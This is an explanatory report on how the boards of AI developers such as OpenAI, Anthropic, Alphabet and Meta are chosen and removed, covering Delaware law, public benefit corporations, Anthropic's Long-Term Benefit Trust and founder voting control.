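# How unelected and long-serving board members affect safety decisions at AI developers

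## How people get seats on an AI developer's board, and what boards decide about safety

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are corporations overseen by boards of directors. Ordinary shareholders did not choose all of these directors. A trust or foundation appoints some, others have seats because they run the company, and some have no fixed date for leaving. Critics and defenders of these arrangements disagree about how they affect safety decisions, meaning decisions to release, delay, restrict or pause an AI system, or to change the rules that govern such decisions.

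### What a board does

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their boards. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places the business of every corporation under the direction of its board. In practice, a board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves long-term plans and leaves daily management to executives. It normally decides by a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting, and it can delegate much of its authority to committees. For instance, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board can require OpenAI to halt a release.

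A board can affect AI safety without voting on a particular system. It can approve or amend the policy under which executives decide on releases, or replace a chief executive whose judgement it no longer trusts. It can also keep some releases for its own vote. When Anthropic described its governance in 2023, it said its board could weigh harm to outsiders against shareholders' returns in decisions such as whether to deploy a particular system.

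*The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, sets out two main duties that directors owe the company and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and keep self-interest out of their decisions, and the duty of care requires them to read the important information critically before deciding. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision that a board made carefully and in good faith, without a conflict of interest among the majority, even if the decision turns out badly. Directors owe the same duties no matter who appointed them, so a director appointed by a trust does not have to vote as the trust wishes.

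Delaware law deals with safety mainly through a branch of directors' duty of loyalty. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for overseeing serious legal and compliance risks, and then to monitor it. A 2019 case about Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker with listeria in its plants, gave the duty some force. Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v Barnhill*, reports that shareholders alleged the board had no food-safety committee, no process for regular food-safety reports and no minuted discussion of repeated positive tests. The Delaware Supreme Court let their suit proceed. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* quotes the court's view that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with federal food rules did not mean the board had monitored food safety. A similar suit over two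 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX survived an early challenge in 2021. *Boeing* (2021), a commentary on that ruling, concluded that directors may not simply leave "mission-critical" risks to senior officers.

The duty is limited, as Boeing's later history shows. After the crashes, its board created an aerospace safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and management presented safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024, a door plug nevertheless blew out of a Boeing jet in mid-air. Shareholders sued, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their claims on August 13, 2026. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), the court reasoned that directors are liable only if they consciously disregard their duty, and that even gross negligence is not enough. None of these cases concerned AI. If courts applied the same rules to an AI developer, its directors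 would have to make sure that reports of grave risks reached them, but would keep very wide discretion over how to respond.

### Ordinary companies, public benefit corporations and nonprofits

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must aim at long-term value for shareholders, and may serve the public's interests only as a means to that end. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also for-profit, but its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and the benefit its charter names is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, but Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*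 that no court had ruled directly on the duties of a PBC's directors until July 29, 2026.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook's ruling in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026) concerned MPower, a student lender that had run short of cash. Two funds that had lent it money offered more, on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. According to the complaint, holders of more than half the stock wrote to object and ask for a shareholder vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote. Cook dismissed the shareholders' suit. He held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no overriding duty to get shareholders the best price when they sell control, because the statute requires them to balance other interests too. He also applied the statute's safe harbour, which protects a balancing decision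 if the directors were informed and disinterested and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. The shareholders' complaint about the search for a better financial offer was not enough, because it concerned only one of the interests the board had to balance.

The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) has strong legal protection if it holds back a profitable AI system, and also if it releases a risky one after informing itself. The law does little to compel caution. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, and only holders of at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing rule (at a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less). At a private company worth $100 billion, a 2% stake is worth $2 billion. A PBC must report on its public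 benefit to shareholders at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. An ordinary company's board can also delay a release, since it can argue that an accident would destroy long-term value and rely on the business judgment rule.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may have voting members, and if it has none, the sitting directors commonly choose their successors. It can also control a for-profit company, as the OpenAI Foundation does. California calls one kind of charity a "nonprofit public benefit corporation", which is easily confused with Delaware's for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC).

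### Selection, length of service and votes

People get seats on a board in four main ways. Shareholders may elect them. A named body, such as a trust, foundation or government, may choose them, which makes them appointed directors. They may hold an ex officio seat, which comes with another post, such as chief executive, and ends with it. Or the sitting members may choose their own successors, which makes the board a self-perpetuating body.

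Tenure is the time a member has served so far, and a term limit is the longest a member may serve. A lifetime seat lasts until death or resignation, while an open-ended seat can be renewed without limit. On a staggered board, only some of the seats come up for election each year. Under Delaware law, directors stay in office after their term ends until a successor takes over, they resign, or they are removed. Section 5220 of the California Corporations Code caps the terms of a nonprofit's elected directors at four years, or six if the nonprofit has no members, but exempts directors selected by an outside "designator". If the nonprofit's rules set no term for such a director, that director stays until the rules change, subject to the code's provisions on removal.

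Each director usually has one vote, but a Delaware charter may give some directors more or less. Observers attend meetings and receive the board's papers but cannot vote. Under section 5047 of the California Corporations Code, a person without a vote is not legally a director, whatever their title. The section also gives ex officio directors the same voting rights as other directors unless the nonprofit's rules limit them. The State Bar of California supported wording of this kind because people often misunderstood the voting rights of ex officio directors.

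An invented AI company with seven people around its board table shows how little one of these properties reveals about the others.

| Person | Who selects | How long the seat lasts | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | All shareholders | One year, renewable without limit; 19 years served | 1 |
| Byrne | All shareholders | Three years, no second term | 1 |
| Costa | A trust | One year, with a limit of six years in all | 1 |
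| Dunn | The same trust | No set term | 2 |
| Evans | Nobody directly; the seat comes with the post of chief executive | As long as Evans keeps the post | 1 |
| Fisher | The sitting directors | Three years, renewable without limit | 1 |
| Grant | A large investor | One year | 0 |

Abbott has served for 19 years and faces a shareholder vote every year. Costa has never faced one and must leave within six years of joining. Costa and Dunn got their seats through the same trust, but Dunn has twice as many votes and no set departure date. Grant hears all of the board's discussions but has no part in its decisions. A reform aimed at "unelected" members would affect Costa but not Abbott, while a ten-year limit on service would remove Abbott but not affect Costa.

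Lifetime board seats are rare at AI developers. The nearest equivalents are seats with no fixed term and founder control, where a founder holds enough shareholder votes to keep a seat as long as he or she wants.

### Why "unelected" is a loose word

Shareholders elect most company directors, but the election is often a formality because the company typically puts up one candidate for each seat. Almost half of the US companies covered by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis use plurality voting for uncontested elections. Under this rule, the candidates with the most votes "for" win, so a single vote can be enough. In *How Plurality Voting Allows Directors to Stay on the Board*, Rourke, Wenger and Wendt (2026) counted 22,635 US director elections in the 2025 season. In 72 of them the candidate failed to get majority support, and only seven of those 72 resigned and left. In *2026 Proxy Season Global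 Trends*, Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026) found 63 such candidates in the 2026 season, of whom four had left their boards. Average support across the Russell 3000, a broad index of US listed companies, was 95.4%, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026).

A trust can elect directors in the full legal sense. Delaware law lets a company's charter give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Anthropic created such a class for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust therefore elects its directors as a stockholder, although ordinary investors have no say in choosing them.

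It is more useful to ask who selects a director, who can remove that director and who benefits from the decision. Of these, the power of removal puts the most pressure on a sitting director. In an ordinary Delaware company, the holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director without cause. If the board is staggered, they need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. When one class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause, so general shareholders can do little if they dislike how a trust's appointee votes. Companies often pay directors in stock, so even if the trustees have no stake in the company, the directors they choose may have one.

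### The case for insulation and the case against it

A director is insulated to the extent that people with a financial stake in a decision cannot punish the director for it. Anthropic's argument for insulation starts from the fact that shareholders can remove or sue directors, and that stock pay ties directors' income to the share price. These pressures encourage directors to favor shareholders' financial interests. That does little harm to customers, suppliers and others who can bargain for themselves. But an AI catastrophe could harm people who have no contract with the developer and cannot charge it for the risk. A director whose seat does not depend on investors is freer to delay a launch even if a competitor goes first. If the argument is right, boards with insulated members should sometimes hold back systems that other boards would release.

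Much the same facts can lead to the opposite expectation. If only shareholders can remove and sue directors, weakening those powers without giving them to anyone else leaves directors answerable to nobody. A director who cannot lose the seat may see little reason to read the papers closely or challenge the chief executive. Rourke and colleagues regard staggered boards and shares with unequal votes as protections against shareholder opposition. Of the 48 companies where directors lacked majority support in 2025, 19 had staggered boards. That figure shows how such directors keep their seats, but it is not evidence that they oversee safety badly.

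Directors who are insulated from shareholders can still depend on management. They learn most of what they know about a company from its executives, and Delaware law protects them when they rely on officers' reports in good faith. Long service can add personal loyalty. In the Blue Bell case, the court doubted the independence of a director named Rankin, who had spent decades at the company, had risen with the help of the family that ran it, and had a building named after him following a community fundraising campaign. A director who can ignore investors may use that freedom to delay a release, but may also use it to speed one up out of ambition or conviction.

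Designers of insulated bodies try to guard against some of this. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman compare Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors, to the directors of a nonprofit hospital. They describe a design in which trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers reassess them often, shareholders who have held large enough stakes for long enough can sue to enforce the trust's terms, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees are therefore only partly insulated. The company may also withhold some information from them, such as customers' confidences. These accounts all come from interested parties. Morley and colleagues were Anthropic's outside counsel on the trust, and Glass Lewis sells voting advice to shareholders. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said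 it was not yet ready to offer it as an example to others.

### Power, influence and outcomes

Formal power is what the law and the company's documents allow a member to do, such as vote, veto or dismiss. A member has influence when the company decides differently than it would have without them, whether the decision is better or worse as a result.

The MPower case shows how a director might influence a decision without voting on it. Two of the company's directors were designees of Tilden Park, one of the lending funds, and did not take part in the board's vote on the initial terms. The company's lawyer and chief executive favoured asking shareholders to approve the deal. According to the complaint, one of the designees, Samuel Alcoff, objected, and the shareholder vote never took place. Alcoff may have swayed his colleagues, or the committee may have reached the same view on its own.

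Outcomes are no more reliable as a guide to a board's effect on safety. Boeing's safety committee had authority and received steady reports, but a door plug came off one of its planes anyway. The committee may still have prevented other accidents, but there would be little evidence of that. Similarly, a delayed AI release may later look wise, but the board may not have influenced the delay if the executives had already decided to wait.

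Anyone assessing a particular board can start by recording who fills each seat, who can remove that person and when the term ends. They can then identify which safety decisions come before those members, and calculate how often a member's vote would be pivotal, meaning that it would change the result given how everyone else votes. Next, they can check the board's past decisions for signs that the member changed any of them. Other boards' experience with term limits, lost votes and changes in who appoints members helps in choosing a reform, which still needs to be tested once it is in place.

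## Recording who appoints and removes directors at OpenAI and Anthropic

The first step in judging a board is to record who can appoint and remove each director. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation has both powers. At Anthropic, a trust shares them with a company owned by Anthropic's founders. Outside investors have little say at either developer.

### Which documents to read and what to record

The first document to consult is a Delaware company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation. It sets out which class of stock elects which directors and whether any director has extra votes. Delaware's Division of Corporations sells copies to anyone, even if the company is private. The bylaws usually cover vacancies, meetings and committees, but the charter overrides them where the two conflict.

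Other rules are in contracts. If a trust fills board seats, its trust agreement governs how trustees get their posts and how anyone can change or end the trust. Shareholders may have promised each other in a voting agreement to elect particular directors. A nonprofit that controls a company may also have made commitments to state attorneys general, who supervise charities.

A company that sells shares to the public must describe most of these arrangements in a prospectus, which it may revise several times. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, filed publicly on October 26 and amended the filing on November 2, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The final prospectus takes precedence over these drafts. After the listing, a US company must report a director's arrival or departure on Form 8-K within four business days. Its annual proxy statement lists directors'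 committees and shareholdings.

For each seat, the record needs eight entries:

- who selects the director, and whether anyone else must consent
- who can remove the director, and whether they need cause
- when the term began and how long it lasts
- whether the director can serve again, and how often
- how many votes the director has, including any casting vote in a tie
- which committees the director sits on
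- any financial interest, such as shares or a job at an investor or supplier
- other boards and jobs

The record should also include empty seats, because a body with the right to choose four directors may have chosen only three. It should distinguish entries that come from a document from those that are inferred. For example, Anthropic did not say who chose Chris Liddell when it announced that he had joined its board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) concluded that the trust had chosen him, since every other seat was accounted for. The inference is sound, but a later filing could show that it is wrong.

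### OpenAI has two boards with mostly the same members

Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Fortune (2026) compares this arrangement to the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI then reorganized its nonprofit as the OpenAI Foundation and its business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them.

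The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring plan for a year and obtained commitments about who could serve on the boards of the Foundation and the public benefit corporation (PBC). The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could not serve on the PBC's board but could observe its meetings. Within a year, the Foundation also needed at least two directors, including that chair, who were not on the PBC's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first such director.

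The second was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. He was appointed in September 2026, shortly before the year was up. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the SSC and attend the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, and will recuse himself there from model evaluations and any matter involving OpenAI. Christiano was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, so he has had a role in overseeing both companies.

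| Foundation director | On the nonprofit's board since | Role on the PBC's board | Role on the SSC | Main job or background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | 2023 | Chair | None | Chief executive of Sierra, an AI company |
| Sam Altman | 2024, after earlier service | Director | None | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Director | Member | Chief executive of Quora |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 2024 | Director | None | Former head of the Gates Foundation |
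| Paul Nakasone | 2024 | Director | Member | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency |
| Nicole Seligman | 2024 | Director | Member | Lawyer, former Sony executive |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 2025 | Director | None | Infrastructure investor |
| Zico Kolter | 2024 | Non-voting observer | Chair | Professor at Carnegie Mellon |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | Non-voting observer | Member | Government adviser on AI |

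The table is based on the board OpenAI announced at the reorganization, but leaves out Larry Summers, who resigned in November 2025, and adds Christiano. The SSC's other four members are the ones OpenAI named in September 2024. Anyone reusing the table should check it against the Foundation's current list of directors and committee members.

The Foundation's board chooses its own members, and there are no shareholders to vote a director out. The announcement of Christiano's appointment does not give a term length, so his seat should be recorded as having no published end date.

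On this list, seven of the Foundation's nine directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they are largely judging themselves when the Foundation decides whether to keep the PBC's directors. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need the support of at least three of the seven to win a vote. The Foundation's power of removal is therefore likely to be a weaker check in practice than it is on paper. It would matter more if the boards shared fewer members, but the attorneys general required only two directors who serve on the Foundation's board alone.

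D'Angelo has the longest unbroken service, at about eight years, and is the only director from the time of Altman's dismissal in 2023 who kept his seat throughout. His company, Quora, runs Poe, which offers customers chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors, so the financial-interest column should include this interest.

Altman's board seat did not come with the job of chief executive (ex officio), at least when he returned to that job in November 2023, since he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. Unless the current bylaws tie the two together, dismissing him as chief executive would not automatically remove him from either board.

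### How Anthropic's trust went from one director to four

Morley and colleagues described a schedule under which Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three. The last stage took effect in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), an automated comparison of claims with Anthropic's charter.

The trust was slower to fill the seats. It chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. The board then grew to seven. Liddell, a former White House official, joined in early 2026. On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Counting Liddell, the trust had chosen four of the seven directors, a majority.

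That majority lasted only a few weeks, until Kreps resigned in May. On October 7, loops reported that the trust had still not replaced him. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust, which was still entitled to a majority, and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

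The table below combines the directors in office shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 with the rules that took effect at the listing.

| Seat | Who selects and removes | Role on the board | Financial interest or main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | General shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote | Director | Chief executive; about 237 million shares after the offering |
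| Daniela Amodei | General shareholders, as above | Chair; nominating committee | President; about 238 million shares after the offering |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders before the listing, general shareholders after it | Director | Partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | Lead independent director | 9,410 restricted stock units |
| Chris Liddell | The trust (inferred) | Safety and risk committee | Proposed purchase of $3 million in shares |
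| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | Safety and risk committee | Chief executive of Novartis |
| Seventh seat, vacant on October 7 | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | Vacant | None |

The shareholdings come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which drew on the prospectus. At the offer price of $83, Dario Amodei's holding would be worth about $19.7 billion, before the cost of exercising the options it includes. Hastings' units would be worth about $780,000. A charitable fund set up by Hastings expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock, but he would not personally own those shares. At least one director the trust chose therefore has a financial stake in Anthropic.

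Some accounts put Dario Amodei's holding before the offering at about 245 million shares, and others at about 241 million. The higher figure includes 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds but that he has the right to vote. It is therefore the right figure for recording who controls the company, though it overstates his personal wealth.

### The trustees choose their own successors

Anthropic designed the trust to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil Buddy Shah, who leads a global health organization, was among the first trustees in 2023 and still chaired the trust in October 2026. Trustees can therefore serve indefinitely unless the trust agreement caps the number of renewals.

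Several newer trustees come from government and economic policy. Anthropic announced on January 21, 2026 that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined the trust. It also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, citing his knowledge of how economies respond to disruption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Trustees who aren't safety researchers can still pick directors who take safety seriously, but they may depend more on advice when judging candidates.

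The trust exercises its power through a single share of Class T stock, which pays nothing and has no vote on general shareholder matters. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust has general authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a blog's reading of the same filing, reports that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss the chief executive. To get a new one, they would have to persuade their directors to act or replace them with others who would.

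*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions, but the prospectus cover mentions only the election and removal of directors. Anthropic must also notify the trust before some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Advance notice would give the trustees time to lobby or replace directors, but it is not a veto. A record should list a veto only with a citation to the clause that grants it.

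### What the Founder LLC controls

Before the offering, Anthropic planned to issue one share of Class F stock to the Founder LLC, a company whose first members are seven co-founders. However much stock Anthropic sells to the public, that share always carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of directors outside Class T.

The LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote within the LLC, so any four can direct its votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member. If the remaining founders can't reach a majority, for example because one has left and the other six split evenly, the LLC's votes generally follow the pattern of Class A shareholders'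 votes.

Public investors buy Class A stock, which has one vote per share. The seven founders also own Class A stock, and after the offering each has about 1.6% of the total vote through their own shares. If all seven voted together, they would have roughly 61% of the general vote, including the Class F share, and could elect and remove the directors in the general shareholders' seats even if every other shareholder opposed them.

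Large business partners have less formal power than one might expect from the size of their investments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the time of the offering and that the chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Anthropic created Class N stock, which has no general vote, for strategic partners. Partners still have influence as suppliers and lenders, but the record should list this under financial interests rather than votes.

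### Why the seventh director needs separate treatment

News reports differ on how many directors the trust chooses. Bilanz reports four of seven. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press story, reports that the trust directly elects three directors, other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates a seventh, who can join or leave only with the consent of the board's nominating committee.

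The prospectus cover helps to settle the matter. A majority of a seven-member board is four, so the seventh director must belong to Class T. The cover also states that the trust "generally" has authority over these directors, a word that leaves room for the committee's consent. Both counts are therefore right in a sense. The trust fills three seats alone and shares control of a fourth. (The same Head Topics article puts the founders' share of the vote at 51%. The figure on the cover is 50.1%.)

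Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", where one holder or group controls the election of directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Head Topics reports that the founders are likely to control the committee.

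If so, the founders could deny the trust a majority by refusing its candidates for the seventh seat. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, so three trust directors facing three others could not easily change the committee to get around the refusal. The trust also could not remove a seventh director who had drifted away from its views unless the committee agreed, so that director would depend less on the trust than Hastings or Narasimhan, even though all three belong to the same class.

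### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share is meant to disappear once most of the founders have gone. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, and each director will serve a three-year term. The Standard notes that large US companies have mostly moved toward electing every director annually instead this century.

With seven seats, the groups would probably contain two, two and three directors. Ordinary shareholders would gain real power over the seats outside Class T, but they might have to wait up to three years to replace a particular director. The trust would keep its class of directors, and no single bloc would hold a majority of the general vote any longer. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

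Staggered terms could also mean that the trust needs cause to remove a director, so a record of the later arrangement should show whether the trust can still remove its directors at will. If it can't, trustees with one-year terms would choose directors whom their successors might be unable to replace for up to three years.

### Who can change or dissolve the trust

Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give the size of the supermajority of shareholders that could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Longterm Wiki's check of an earlier charter found two routes that applied from November 2025, one starting with approval from holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock and the other requiring 85% of the voting power. The check was automated, so these numbers still need to be confirmed in the charter.

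Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026, and loops found no clause in that version that would let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

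With its listing, Anthropic created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders, which carries votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. His list of main findings does not give the percentages required, which should be in the "Description of Capital Stock" in the final prospectus and in the charter that took effect at the listing.

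If his reading is right, the most important change since 2023 is in who has to agree. A threshold of 85% of the voting power would have needed wide support among investors, while founders and employees acting together would need no support from the public. That protects the trust from shareholders who want faster profits, but gives it less protection from the people who run the company. Employees may resist the founders if they care about the trust's purpose, but they also work for the founders, and many own stock.

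Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust will lose its Class T stock. The Standard quotes the company's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions regardless of who held the stock, though few people could sue to enforce those provisions.

### What Anthropic has not clearly published

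In early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor the voting agreement was public. The charter's reference to the voting agreement suggests that the trust is a party to it. loops raised the possibility that the voting agreement binds the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. No evidence has emerged that it does, but because the question is important, a record should mark the trust's freedom of choice as unconfirmed.

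The registration statement made many contracts public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) covers 33 exhibits, including terms that cap Amazon's stake at 12%. Anthropic (2026) announced the completion of the offering on November 20. None of these accounts establishes that the company released the trust agreement with the listing. The exhibit index attached to the registration statement and its amendments would show whether it did, but until someone finds the agreement there, its terms should count as unpublished.

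Several entries in the record depend on the missing terms, including how many trustees must agree before the trust elects or removes a director and what happens if they are evenly divided. The terms would also show whether anyone outside the trust can block a new trustee, whether renewals have a limit, and how a trustee can lose the post before the year is up.

### Is the trust powerless on paper?

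Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the blog AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the thresholds for stockholder action.

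Later events have weakened part of this argument. The trust has filled several seats and appears to have chosen both known members of the board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic has also described the trust's authority in a securities filing, where investors can sue over false statements. The trust is not powerless against ordinary investors, because public shareholders can't outvote the founders on general matters and the trust's share gives it a separate right to elect directors.

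The argument is stronger when applied to the founders. They may be able to block the trust's fourth director through the nominating committee, or overrule the trust with employees' support. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust could hold Anthropic to account on matters such as AI safety only to a limited extent, according to Head Topics. The trust's appointments are weak evidence against this objection, because the founders may have welcomed every one of them. A case where the trust appointed or removed a director against the founders' wishes and the decision stood would be better evidence, but none is publicly known.

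## Founders and long-serving directors at other AI developers

A director who faces election every year can still stay for decades if the same people control every vote. Identifying such a seat requires looking at both its formal term and the voting power of whoever could end it. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, and Meta both elect all their directors annually, but founders hold most of the votes at each company. At SpaceX, which now contains the AI developer xAI, no one but Elon Musk can remove him.

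On a founder-controlled board, the other directors keep their seats at each annual election only if the founder still wants them there. Anthropic's founders have similar power, through the Founder LLC, over the board seats that the trust does not elect.

### Who renews the seats at Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have enough votes to decide its board elections. Candidates need a majority of the votes to win, and shareholders can remove a director with or without cause. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Page's voting power at 27.4% and Brin's at 25.3%, a total of 52.7%. They had these votes with about 11% of the voting shares because they own most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one.

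Neither founder has a majority alone, so Brin would need support from holders of slightly more than half of the remaining votes to remove Page from the board. If the founders agree, the other shareholders combined can't outvote them. All ten directors won re-election in June 2026, and all ten shareholder proposals failed.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, controls 60.8% of the company's votes through about 13% of its shares, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on which directors stay. However, he can't formally add a candidate to the company's slate without the approval of Meta's independent nominating committee, which has sole authority to recommend candidates for the board.

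Meta's board defends the unequal votes by arguing that they let directors and managers focus on the long term. Anthropic makes a similar case for insulating directors from investors. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, however, Zuckerberg has a large financial stake, about 342 million shares. He can ignore other investors' impatience, but a delayed product could still cost him a lot of money.

At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, one shareholder proposal dealt with the company's unequal voting rights and another asked it to publish vote results separately for each class of stock. Barchart (2026) reports that shareholders rejected the outside proposals. Zuckerberg's votes were enough to defeat them, so without separate results for each class, it is unclear what other investors wanted.

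Meta's directors would become harder to replace if Zuckerberg lost control. Once Class B shares carry less than half of the total vote, the board automatically splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, and only the board can fill vacancies. Zuckerberg could sell about a third of his holding before reaching that point, assuming his Class B shares became Class A shares when sold. After that point, public investors would have a majority of the votes but could replace only about four of the twelve directors at each annual meeting.

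### How long Alphabet's and Meta's directors have served

The two companies' proxy statements give the year each director joined.

| Director since | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Ram Shriram | |
| 1999 | John Doerr | |
| 2004 | John Hennessy (chair) | Mark Zuckerberg (chair and chief executive) |
| 2008 | | Marc Andreessen |
| 2016 | Roger Ferguson | |
| 2017 | Sundar Pichai (chief executive) | |
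| 2019 | Frances Arnold, Robin Washington | Peggy Alford |
| 2020 | | Andrew Houston, Nancy Killefer, Robert Kimmitt |
| 2022 | Marty Chávez | Tony Xu |
| 2024 | | John Arnold, John Elkann, Charles Songhurst, Dana White |
| 2025 | | Patrick Collison |

As of 2026, Alphabet's ten directors have served for a mean of 17 years and a median of 16, counting from the year each joined. Neither figure is typical of the members, because five have served for at least 22 years and the other five for ten or fewer. The longest-serving independent directors are Shriram (28 years), Doerr (27) and Hennessy (22).

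Meta's mean tenure is 6.5 years and its median is 5. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has served for 18 years, but no other independent director has served for more than seven. The board has also changed a lot recently. Hock Tan and Tracey Travis retired from it at the 2026 meeting. Dina Powell McCormick joined the board in 2025, left that December and became Meta's president.

Average tenure is therefore a poor guide to who has power. Meta has the newer board, but Zuckerberg controls its elections. A ten-year limit would remove him and Andreessen, but Zuckerberg would keep his shares and could choose both replacements. At Alphabet, the same limit would remove five of the ten directors, including both founders, who could also elect their replacements. Ferguson, who has served about ten years, would be the next to reach the limit.

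Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, revised in January 2026, reject term limits on the grounds that directors contribute more as their understanding of the company grows. That is plausible for a business as complicated as Google, but the same argument would justify any length of service. Alphabet relies instead on its governance committee to monitor directors' performance and tenure. The committee's only members are Hennessy and Arnold. Hennessy, who has been a director for 22 years, chairs it and so leads the review of whether other long-serving directors should stay.

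Alphabet and Meta both classify their longest-serving outside directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules, but that label doesn't rule out business ties. Doerr chairs the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, whose funds put about $120 million into Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. He also controls 1.6% of Alphabet's votes. Alphabet reports that he has no material interest in the transactions it disclosed. Andreessen's firm had a stake in WaveForms AI, which Meta bought in 2025, and Meta's board decided that this did not compromise his independence.

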